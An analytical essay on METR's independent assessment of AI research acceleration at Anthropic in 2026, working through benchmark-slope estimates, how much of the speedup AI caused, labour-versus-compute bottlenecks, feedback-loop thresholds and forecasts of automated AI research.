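METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. Lorica adds that they also saw employee surveys.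 They did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The conclusion covers tasks with a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR is uncertain how far the gains carry over to the messier work people do.

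The published part of the case rests on the AECI:

| METR's estimate | Slope ratio since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

The interval in the first row is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models. The second row mostly reflects an assumption about how task difficulty is spread within a benchmark. METR tried other assumptions, and most of them fitted the data about equally well.

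This assumption matters a great deal. Suppose models solve every task whose difficulty is below their capability, and the benchmark score rises from 50% to 90% in one year and from 90% to 99% in the next. How much capability grew each year then depends on how many very hard tasks the benchmark contains.

| Assumed spread of difficulty | First year's gain | Second year's gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
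| Normal (few very hard tasks) | 1.28 | 1.04 | 0.82 |
| Logistic (as in the formula above) | 2.20 | 2.40 | 1.09 |
| Double exponential (more very hard tasks) | 1.61 | 2.30 | 1.43 |

One analyst would report that progress had slowed by 18%, and another, using the same two scores, would report that it had sped up by 43%. Using many benchmarks of different difficulty reduces this problem but can't remove it while the newest models score near the top of most of them.

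METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their models a poor standard for judging Anthropic's.

The index can also miss progress that matters for research. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz discusses an unreleased Anthropic model that scored only 1.5 AECI points above Claude Mythos 5, which he estimates is about a month's progress. But the model was noticeably better for internal use, and it did much better than Mythos Preview on a test of how well it could stand in for Anthropic's researchers. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic hadn't given the model the usual range of general skills because the company never meant to release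 it.

### One exceptional model, or a steeper trend?

Anthropic calculated that Mythos Preview scored 5.8 AECI points above the older trend, which put it about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, released afterwards, scored only one point above that trend. A sceptic could reasonably have said at that point that Anthropic had made one exceptional model and was otherwise progressing as before.

A single jump in scores can look like a faster trend for a while. Suppose scores rise by 15 points a year throughout, apart from one jump of 6 points within the first six months of the later period. Six months into that period, scores have risen by 13.5 points, which looks like 1.8 times the old rate. After a year they have risen by 21 points, and the ratio has dropped to 1.4. After two years it is 1.2.

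The ratio at Anthropic rose instead. It was about 1.7 in an earlier system card, the document Anthropic publishes with a new model, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Adding the recent internal models raised it to about 1.9. This is the best public evidence against a jump alone, and no outsider could have obtained it from released models.

A jump followed by a smaller acceleration remains possible. When dprkay used Claude to refit METR's graph, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one matched the data well. Scores would rise almost as much over the whole year as in METR's version, but the outlook for later years would be different, because a company can't count on another jump of that size every year.

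### How much of it did AI cause?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it calls this judgement substantially uncertain. On a simple reading, 80% of the extra 0.9 comes from AI. Without AI, Anthropic would then have moved at 1.18 times the old pace instead of 1.9 times, so AI would have multiplied the pace by 1.6. If AI caused only half of the acceleration, the factor would be 1.3. Both factors slightly understate AI's full effect because Claude Code was already in use for the last eight months of the baseline period.

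METR confidently rules out only one rival cause, faster growth in training computation. Anthropic did train its models with more computation, but it had also been doing so before October 2025, and growth that continues at the same rate can't explain a change of slope.

One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speedup. Anthropic was already growing quickly before October 2025, so hiring explains it only if hiring also accelerated or the newer recruits were unusually valuable. METR saw the headcount figures, but Bot Mutiny does not list hiring among the causes it excluded.

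METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have got large-scale reasoning training to work a year later than OpenAI. The best models' scores on the ordinary ECI began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Almost all of that change came from OpenAI's models. Scores for Anthropic's models kept rising at their earlier rate until late 2025, when that rate also roughly doubled.

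This is a serious challenge to METR's 80%. OpenAI's faster pace lasted well beyond the initial change, although the agents of 2024 were too weak to have caused it. So a steeper slope can last a year without AI researchers sustaining it. If agents now double the pace of research generally, OpenAI's models should also be showing a second break, but nostalgebraist sees only one for each company. The comparison is limited because it uses public models and noisy data, and OpenAI may have stronger models it hasn't released.

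The interviews give some support to METR's view. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Researchers also described "signs of life" in more autonomous work, although AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. But Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI.

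Even if faster researchers started the acceleration, they may not deserve most of the credit. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that ideas need testing, and that a company whose researchers have more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more computation for experiments. This is separate from the computation that trains the final model, which METR ruled out. In the model he uses, the pace of software progress is proportional to

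(labour)^0.55 × (experiment computation)^0.45

If AI makes labour three times as effective, the pace increases by a factor of 1.83. If the company also triples its experiment computation, the pace triples. On a logarithmic scale, labour then accounts for 55% of the gain, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half.

Anthropic could afford more computation. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that its revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, and notes that more revenue means more money for computation. But having a reason to buy computation and the money to do so doesn't show how much Anthropic bought. The dispute is also partly about what counts as caused by AI. If the company rented extra chips only because its researchers could now use them, AI caused that purchase too. The distinction between faster researchers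 and extra chips matters if chips become scarce, because the researchers would still be faster but could no longer test all their ideas.

Tuning to benchmarks could raise the index without any general improvement. Most of the AECI's benchmarks are internal, so Anthropic could train for them more easily than other companies could. Well-specified tasks also suit reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct answers. If Anthropic put more effort into such training after October 2025, its models' progress could have sped up on these tasks and much less on everything else. The published evidence doesn't rule this out.

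### What Anthropic removed

METR based its conclusions on more than the AECI. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR writes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that they made the work harder to check.

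METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure about them, so the evidence doesn't settle the matter. Readers have to trust METR's judgement on the 80% in particular, because the reasons behind that figure are also hidden.

There are some reasons to trust METR's findings. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions and accepted no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. However, METR needs companies to keep letting it in, and says that criticising redactions could affect its access. One member of the team had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed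 the member's work. METR was also due to check how Anthropic divides its computation between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic cancelled the check before METR had reached a conclusion.

Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. The public version of its August risk report described a significant speedup of less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought a speedup above two was plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they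 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

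## How faster researchers become faster AI progress

Anthropic's staff say AI makes them about 12 times as fast, while METR estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Both figures could be right. Better algorithms depend on experiments as well as researchers, so speeding up only the researchers speeds up algorithmic progress by less. Better models depend on training computation as well as algorithms, so model progress speeds up by even less.

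### Cotra's calculation

Suppose a company trains with four times as much computation as last year, and its algorithms need a third as much for the same result. Its effective compute has grown twelvefold, the product of the two gains. Because growth factors multiply, their logarithms add, so better algorithms account for ln 3 / ln 12, or 44%, of that year's growth.

Let *s* be the share of past growth that came from algorithms. If algorithmic progress becomes *a* times as fast and training computation grows as before, total progress becomes *P* times as fast, where

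P = s · a + (1 − s)

A doubling means *P* = 2, which requires

a = (1 + s) / s

Algorithmic progress then has to be 3 times as fast if *s* is one half, and 2.5 times if it is two thirds. Published growth rates give similar results. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that training computation grows four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency three- to tenfold. If training computation grows 4.5-fold, *s* is between 0.42 and 0.60, and *a* is between 2.7 and 3.4. Cotra uses a range of about 2 to 3 because both the size of METR's speedup and AI's part in it are uncertain.

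The next step is from algorithms to labour. Cotra's equal weights for labour and experiment computation mean that

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ (labour)^½ × (experiment computation)^½

If experiment computation grows no faster than before, the labour multiplier has to be the square of *a*. Her range of 2 to 3 for *a* therefore implies a labour multiplier of 4 to 9.

Anthropic could have needed less than that if it also bought more computation for experiments, as Tadepalli expects. If it had increased both by the same factor, the two exponents would add up to 1, and a multiplier of 2 to 3 would be enough. He concludes that rules restricting research computation would slow AI progress more than METR's attribution to AI suggests.

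The share *s* may also be misleading. Epoch AI suggests that much of the measured efficiency gain came from better data and from a few changes that help more at larger training scales. Researchers could not have produced the scale-dependent part without the extra training computation. If only a third of past growth was independent of that extra computation, algorithmic progress would have to be 4 times as fast to double the total, which would take a labour multiplier of 16.

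### Why she arrives at ten

Cotra's figure of 4 to 9 is what it takes to start progressing twice as fast. Staying at that pace takes more, because researchers use up the easy improvements sooner. Before AI helped much, companies made up for the dwindling supply of easy improvements by hiring more people and buying more computers. Hiring has not sped up enough to match the new pace, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to maintain that pace.

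For example, suppose that algorithmic efficiency used to triple every year, and that research effort had to triple every year to achieve this. The company then doubles its pace of algorithmic progress, with a labour multiplier of 4. After five months its algorithms are 2.5 times as efficient as at the start, compared with 1.58 times at the old pace. This makes them 1.58 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, so the next improvement takes 1.58 times as much effort. If labour alone supplies this, it has to increase by a factor of 1.58 squared, or 2.5, which raises the labour multiplier needed from 4 to 10.

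Cotra also estimates a multiplier of about 10, though she considers it very uncertain. The result is sensitive to how much faster algorithmic progress has to be. In the example, if it had to be 2.5 times as fast instead of twice as fast, the multiplier would start at 6.25 and reach 25 after the same five months. Cotra notes that 10 is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. This is weak support, because an informal poll and such a sensitive calculation could easily match by chance.

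### When experiments can't keep up

Cotra's square comes from an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and experiment computation. With that value, enough labour can always compensate for a shortage of chips. A lower elasticity sets a limit. The constant-elasticity function from the analysis of software releases gives the pace of algorithmic progress, relative to before, as

G = [½ K^ρ + ½ L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

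Here *L* is the labour multiplier, *K* is experiment computation relative to its old path, and *σ* is the elasticity. If *K* stays at 1 and *σ* is below 1, *G* cannot exceed 2^(σ/(1−σ)), however large *L* becomes. The last two columns below give the *L* that would double total progress.

| Elasticity | Highest possible pace of algorithmic progress | Labour needed if *s* = 2/3 | Labour needed if *s* = 1/2 |
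|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no limit | 4.7 | 6.1 |
| 1 | no limit | 6.25 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 8.2 | 14 |
| 0.7 | 5.0 | 12 | 26 |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 40 | impossible |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | impossible | impossible |

At an elasticity of 0.5, even infinitely fast researchers would make total progress only 1.5 to 1.67 times as fast. A modest change in the elasticity, which nobody has measured well, therefore determines whether researchers could double total progress by working 6 times as fast or couldn't double it however fast they worked.

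Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changes in wages and the price of computation between 2014 and 2024. When computation becomes cheaper relative to staff, a company that can easily replace staff with computation will buy much more computation per employee. The elasticity is the percentage rise in computation per employee for each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computation.

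The first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and computation was 2.58, which would make them very good substitutes. The second estimate allowed for the growth of frontier models, since testing an idea on a model close to the best available takes more computation every year. It was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the economic model used, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

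The estimates conflict because a unit of computation became much cheaper relative to wages, while frontier models grew so fast that an experiment near the frontier became more expensive. Companies bought far more computation per employee, which looks like substitution of computation for labor. But they also kept paying for the more expensive experiments and spent a smaller share of their budgets on staff, which is what we would expect if researchers can't replace experiments.

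Neither number is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They had no figures for research computation in most of those years, so they assumed it was always a third of training computation. The number of near-frontier experiments a company could run therefore never changed in their data, although it is one of the two inputs whose substitution they wanted to measure. Cunningham and his co-authors cite a very different split for OpenAI in 2024, with only 10% of R&D computation going to final training runs. A different split would not change the estimates if it had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

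Most AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint, and one said their field already had a backlog of experiments. But according to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If AI did double the pace of progress there by speeding up labour alone, the elasticity must be at least 0.57. It could be lower if Anthropic also bought more computation for experiments.

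A shortage of chips matters less if researchers learn more from each experiment. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists several ways to cope with the shortage, including predicting the results of large experiments from small ones and using less compute for each experiment. AI could also choose better experiments, and researchers have measured how well it does so.

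### Choosing better experiments

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how efficiently AI uses computation for experiments. They wrote eight open-ended research tasks on subjects such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it on one Nvidia H100 chip. The model then reads the results and decides what to try next, repeating the process for up to 40 hours of chip time.

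Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, who worked under the same rules and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. They compared each model with the best human attempt. If the expert needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a score and the model needs 10, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

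Their final scores, however, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The two trends differ because most runs improve quickly at first and slowly later. Suppose an expert gets 95% of the way to a final score in the first 10 of 40 hours. A model that finishes at 95% has a multiplier of 0.25, and one that finishes at 100% has a multiplier of 1, so a slightly better result counts as a fourfold gain in efficiency. That is reasonable if companies want the same result with less computation, but it doesn't mean the models' results are four times as good.

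In the formula for *G*, a compute multiplier of *q* has the same effect as *q* times as many chips for experiments, so it multiplies the highest possible pace of algorithmic progress by *q*. With an elasticity of 0.5 and *q* = 2.3, that limit rises from 2.0 to 4.6. A labour multiplier of 2.7 to 4.3 is then enough to double total progress, which was impossible at this elasticity without the compute multiplier.

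That calculation probably overstates how much today's models help. It assumes that the gain on eight small tasks carries over to the work of a leading company, and that the company's researchers choose experiments no better than the recruited experts did. The models did not have to choose the problems, which gave clear scores within minutes and needed only one chip. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an older model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to establish the size of the drop. Models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from chance, because they rarely repeated an experiment.

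None of the 540 classified model submissions contained a component new to the literature, and neither did any of the experts' official submissions. The test therefore gives little evidence about whether people still have an advantage in coming up with new ideas.

### When the feedback sustains itself

The analysis so far covers how much a fixed labour multiplier speeds up progress. If better models also raise the multiplier, progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips. This depends on whether AI improves faster than the remaining problems get harder.

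Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with AI researchers that each write one paper a month. After they have written enough papers, the software becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling takes more papers because the easy ideas have already been found.

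| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed, tripling each time | Months | Papers needed, rising by half each time | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

If the number of papers needed triples with each doubling, progress slows down. If it rises by half, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and any number of doublings takes no more than eight months in total. Physical limits would eventually stop the process, but many doublings could happen first.

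Eth and Davidson use *r* for the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last at *r* = 0.7 and 37% less time at *r* = 3. They cite Epoch AI's estimates of 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. They conclude that *r* is probably above 1 for AI software.

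Those estimates overstate the effect of researchers alone, because the gains also depended on more chips. Suppose software doubled each time the number of researchers and the computation for their experiments both doubled. The measured *r* would be 1. But if the two inputs matter equally, doubling only the researchers would have improved software by a factor of √2, an *r* of 0.5. A feedback loop on a fixed stock of chips would therefore require a measured *r* above 2 instead of 1, and the estimate for image recognition falls short of that.

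Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms reduce the computation each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. But Whitfill and Wu's analysis implies that better algorithms don't allow more tests if researchers have to test ideas on models near the frontier, because a frontier model still takes as much computation as the company can afford. The benefit therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from small models. Whitfill and Wu also show that if the elasticity is below 1, progress can accelerate without limit only if improvements become easier to find as algorithms get better. In that case, human researchers could have set off this acceleration without help from AI.

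Cunningham and colleagues express the condition as a product of three numbers:

return to research × rise in research effort per unit of capability × rise in capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

They put the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, the ECI, which rises by about 4.5 points when efficiency doubles, or about 6.5 points per unit increase in its natural logarithm. The condition therefore holds if one extra ECI point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

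To see whether it does, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If AI had no effect on researchers' productivity at the start and had quadrupled it by the end, the figure Anthropic reported from its April 2026 staff survey, each point added about 9% (ln 4 / 16). Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.6, well below 1.

Even 9% is too high, because it treats a gain in labour as an equal gain in all research effort. If experiments matter as much as labour, a fourfold labour multiplier only doubles research effort, and each point adds about 4%. The 12-fold gain reported in October would not bring the average since early 2025 above the threshold either. To do so, it would have to come from models no more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Opus 4.8 was already 16 points above it.

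But the average can hide a recent change. The condition depends on how much the next point adds, and a point probably adds more now that agents can do whole experiments than when they could only complete code. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) calls the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the model and says a long, rapid acceleration remains possible.

TasteVal offers a partial measurement of it. The best models' compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 ECI points since December 2025, so each point makes experiment computation about 15% more productive. Jaffe and Sherburn combine this with the gain from better AI researchers. If a company spends a share *k* of its research budget on running AI researchers and a share *x* on experiments, one more point raises research effort by

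γ · k + 0.151 · x

where *γ* is the gain in the work of AI researchers from one more point, which Cunningham and colleagues put at 0.15 to 0.3. The threshold is 0.154.

A company that spends half its budget on AI researchers, half on experiments and nothing on human researchers would get 0.15 to 0.23, which is above the threshold for almost the whole range of *γ*. A company that splits its budget equally between human researchers, AI researchers and experiments would get 0.10 to 0.15, just below the threshold. So on these figures the feedback might sustain itself soon after companies stop relying on human researchers, but probably not before. This result depends on the assumption that TasteVal's trend also holds for full-scale research.

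### Growth spurts

A loop can pass the threshold and later fall below it. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an algorithm with two parts, only one of which AI can improve. If each part uses half the computation and AI makes one part ten times as efficient, the whole algorithm becomes 1.8 times as efficient. However much AI improves that part, the whole can never become more than twice as efficient. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until AI could improve the other part too.

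Some parts also have little room for improvement, such as training code that already wastes little of its running time. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps with an apple harvest, with easy gains as the low-hanging fruit. An agent that picks all the fruit within its reach in one month will make impressive gains that month, but it will need a longer reach to repeat them.

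Progress may also stall on work that only people can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes technology that gets more AI research out of each chip from technology that reduces the share of tasks that need a human. Under Amdahl's law, if people must do 10% of the work, research can become at most ten times as fast, and halving their share raises the limit to 20 times. More efficient AI therefore can't sustain a feedback loop unless AI also becomes able to do new kinds of research task.

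Companies can relieve some of these shortages by spending the revenue from better models on chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that this creates additional feedback loops, so progress could keep accelerating itself even if the software loop is too weak to sustain that alone. These additional loops would be slower, since factories and power stations take longer to build than software.

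The feedback loop could also strongly improve only the skills that drive it. AI that excels at well-defined optimisation could speed up algorithmic progress while improving little at work that is hard to grade. METR's doubling trend, which covers gradable tasks, is compatible with that.

### Would a fourfold gain have shown?

When Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity in spring 2026, Ryan Greenblatt calculated for Redwood Research what a labour multiplier of 4 would do. He gave labour an exponent of 0.55 and attributed two thirds of AI progress to algorithms:

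4^0.55 ≈ 2.15

⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓ ≈ 1.75

A true multiplier of 4 would thus make Anthropic's models improve about 1.75 times as fast, which should become visible in their scores. Greenblatt's best guess was a multiplier of 1.55, which would make them improve only 1.18 times as fast. He was unsure of the exponent, and with values between 0.3 and 0.7, a multiplier of 4 would make the models improve 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast.

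The acceleration METR has since measured makes Greenblatt's guess of 1.55 look too low. On the simple reading of METR's estimates, AI multiplied the pace of progress by 1.6 over the year to October 2026. By Greenblatt's formula, this requires a labour multiplier of 3.2. He was writing in April, midway through that year, so 3.2 is a reasonable estimate for that time, and diminishing returns would push it higher. If AI caused only half of the acceleration and Anthropic expanded its experiments as fast as its labour, a multiplier of about 1.45 would have been enough, so his guess is still possible. The true figure for April was probably between his guess and the staff's.

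Greenblatt also disputed Anthropic's estimate that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of roughly 40, about ten times what it was then observing. His formula gives 5.3, and he understood the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to imply about 8. Anthropic's figure would be right if the elasticity between labour and computation were 0.6 and two thirds of progress came from algorithms. But six months later the pace had roughly doubled, and even the staff's own estimates of their speedup had reached only 12. Unless most of the acceleration had other causes, doubling the pace takes an uplift far below 40.

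## What flat output figures imply for forecasts of automated AI research

Sceptics argue that if agents made programmers several times faster, there would be far more finished software. Because there is only slightly more, they conclude that agents can't be speeding up AI research much either, and that forecasts of AI soon doing this research alone must be wrong. *The Wire* (2026), a news page on the prediction-tracking site AI Forecast Ledger, similarly lists an October study as bearing on the forecast of a "superhuman coder" by 2027. The study found that human review absorbed the gains from coding agents.

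### How far a flat figure should move belief

Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it was more likely under that hypothesis. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI is making AI research at least 1.5 times as fast and that it isn't. She thinks releases had a 90% chance of staying nearly flat if research is slow and an 80% chance if it is fast. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that research is fast, given a flat count, is

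(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.47

The flat count lowered her belief from 50% to 47%. If she had thought a flat count had only a 20% chance of occurring under fast research, her belief would have fallen to 18%.

The higher figure is easier to defend. The number of releases hardly changes once the amount of code has doubled, and even a doubling of AI researchers' output could not show up in national statistics. Neither figure includes the experiments that AI companies run for themselves.

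METR's assessment of Anthropic is stronger evidence because it measured the pace of AI progress itself. Suppose a result like METR's had a 60% chance of appearing if AI is making research fast and a 20% chance if it isn't, since hiring or benchmark tuning could also produce it. That result would raise the probability that AI is making research fast from 47% to 73%.

### If AI companies have the same bottlenecks

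A sceptic can reply that 80% is far too high. AI companies also need people to decide what is worth doing, check the results and notice mistakes. If these jobs limit output everywhere, the release count accurately measures a small gain, and AI companies will pile up unused experiments as software firms pile up unused code. A large rise in finished software would then usually accompany a large speedup of AI research. If the chance of a flat count under fast research is 30% instead, belief in fast research falls from 50% to 25%. METR's result would bring it back to 50%.

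The sceptic can explain most of Anthropic's figures. Its eightfold rise in merged code resembles the rise in code on GitHub that led to few extra releases, and developers have overestimated their own speedup before. METR's doubling is harder to explain. The sceptic has to attribute it mostly to other causes, or to easy gains that will end once agents have done the work that is simple to check.

Anthropic describes a stall as one of three possible futures but, according to The Decoder, considers it unlikely because it has seen no flattening so far. Whether it sees flattening depends on which measure it uses, because coding speed can keep rising steeply after output has levelled off.

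The comparison with software firms may be weaker where the work differs. Much AI research comes with a score, such as how fast training code runs or how well a model predicts text. An agent can try hundreds of changes and keep the ones that improve the score, without anyone reading the rest. A payroll company has no comparable score for whether customers will want a feature. But METR's doubling covers tasks with clear scores, so it is weak evidence of similar progress on other tasks.

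The Decoder reports Anthropic's argument that progress could compound even if people keep choosing the direction of research, because those decisions are only a single-digit percentage of the total work. If people did 5% of the work, the labour multiplier could be as high as 20. For the sceptic to be right, the human share must be much larger or include work that AI companies can't reorganise.

AI companies seem able to reorganise quickly. The software firm that He and colleagues studied handed much of its code review to AI within a year, and AI companies have a stronger incentive to do the same because a few months' lead is worth so much to them. But new procedures would not help with a job that only people can do.

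AI companies can also use their models before anyone else, but this explains less of the gap than it might seem. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before its public announcement, according to the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. One of its forecasters estimates that the gain from AI, meaning the multiplier minus 1, doubles every five months. At that rate, six weeks of early access increases the gain by about a fifth.

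The age of the software studies matters more. Chen and Stratton's data end in March 2026. If the gain kept growing at the same rate, it would have tripled in the eight months since, raising a multiplier of 1.2 to 1.6.

The need for computation supports the sceptic's case, because an AI company often can't test an idea without thousands of chips. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that engineers who write and debug experiments in hours still have to wait for cluster time, power and clean data, but he gives no measurements of these delays. METR found no clear bottleneck, but Anthropic redacted the details. Releases of ordinary software can't show how much such delays hold back AI research, because a software firm can ship a feature without renting thousands of chips.

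### From a speedup to a date

Forecasters use measurements of AI's present speedup as an input to their models. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), published in February, sets out one with eight parameters. It has two main equations:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + (C·S / E)^(−v))

*S* is the efficiency of AI software and *S′* its rate of improvement. *L* is the number of human researchers, *C* is computation, and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so each gets 1/(1 − *f*) times as much human labour as before. The exponent *β* measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* measures how quickly *f* rises after that.

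The model starts in January 2026 with AI able to do 25% to 50% of the tasks, which means a multiplier of 1.33 to 2. Software efficiency is growing fivefold a year and computation 2.6-fold. Most simulations reach 99% automation in the early to mid-2030s, with a median in 2032, and produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research by 2035.

Several of the model's assumptions are deliberately cautious. AI never does every task, and extra work on automated tasks can't make up for a shortage of human work on the others. But labour and computation can replace each other fairly easily in the model, which tends to make its forecast dates earlier. METR's Thomas Kwa, who built the model in about 15 hours, calls the parameter values educated guesses. He also doubts that anyone can test the model on past data, because AI did so little of the research before 2025.

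The second equation implies a simple rule for the multiplier, *U*. Since *U* is 1/(1 − *f*),

U − 1 = f / (1 − f) = (C·S / E)^v

The gain, *U* − 1, doubles each time effective compute grows by a fixed factor. With *v* near the middle of METR's range and effective compute growing 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6), the gain doubles about every nine months.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, used the same kind of rule to forecast an "Automated Coder". This is AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They assumed that this happens when AI makes coding 20 times as fast. If the speedup is *U* now and the gain doubles every *D* months, the wait is

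D · log₂(19 / (U − 1)) months

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speedup of 2 and a doubling time of five months. Those estimates imply a wait of 21 months, until May 2028.

The table applies both rules to different multipliers, as if someone had measured them in December 2026. The first row uses the lowest estimate from METR's second trial. For the last column, automation reaches 99% when the multiplier reaches 100.

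| Present multiplier | Automated Coder (gain doubles every 5 months) | 99% automation (gain doubles every 9 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | August 2030 | mid-2035 |
| 1.5 | February 2029 | late 2032 |
| 3 | April 2028 | early 2031 |
| 10 | May 2027 | mid-2029 |

The dates in the last column are probably too early, because in METR's full model computation and staff grow more slowly after 2029. For a given labour multiplier, though, the dates in both columns may be somewhat too late. This is because the first rule is about coding, which AI speeds up more than the rest of the work, and the second treats the multiplier as extra headcount, which achieves less than the same increase in everyone's speed.

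The forecast date depends more on how quickly the gain from AI doubles than on the present multiplier. Someone who believes the multiplier is 1.04 expects an Automated Coder only 18 months later than someone who believes it is 1.5. Doubling today's gain brings the date forward by one doubling time, while making the doubling time twice as long doubles the whole wait. With a speedup of 2 and a doubling time of ten months, Kokotajlo's forecast would have been early 2030.

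The doubling time is hard to measure. The August update relies partly on Anthropic's staff surveys, in which the reported speedup rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain above 1 therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about three and a half months because Mythos Preview was unusually far above Anthropic's earlier trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for more cautious colleagues.

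The calculation is sensitive to error because the first figure is so close to 1. If staff overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.5, as developers did in METR's first trial, the true figure was 0.83 rather than 1.25, which means AI was slowing them down and there was no gain to double. The surveys also reported different statistics. The earlier figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest Claude Code users, while the later one is a geometric mean.

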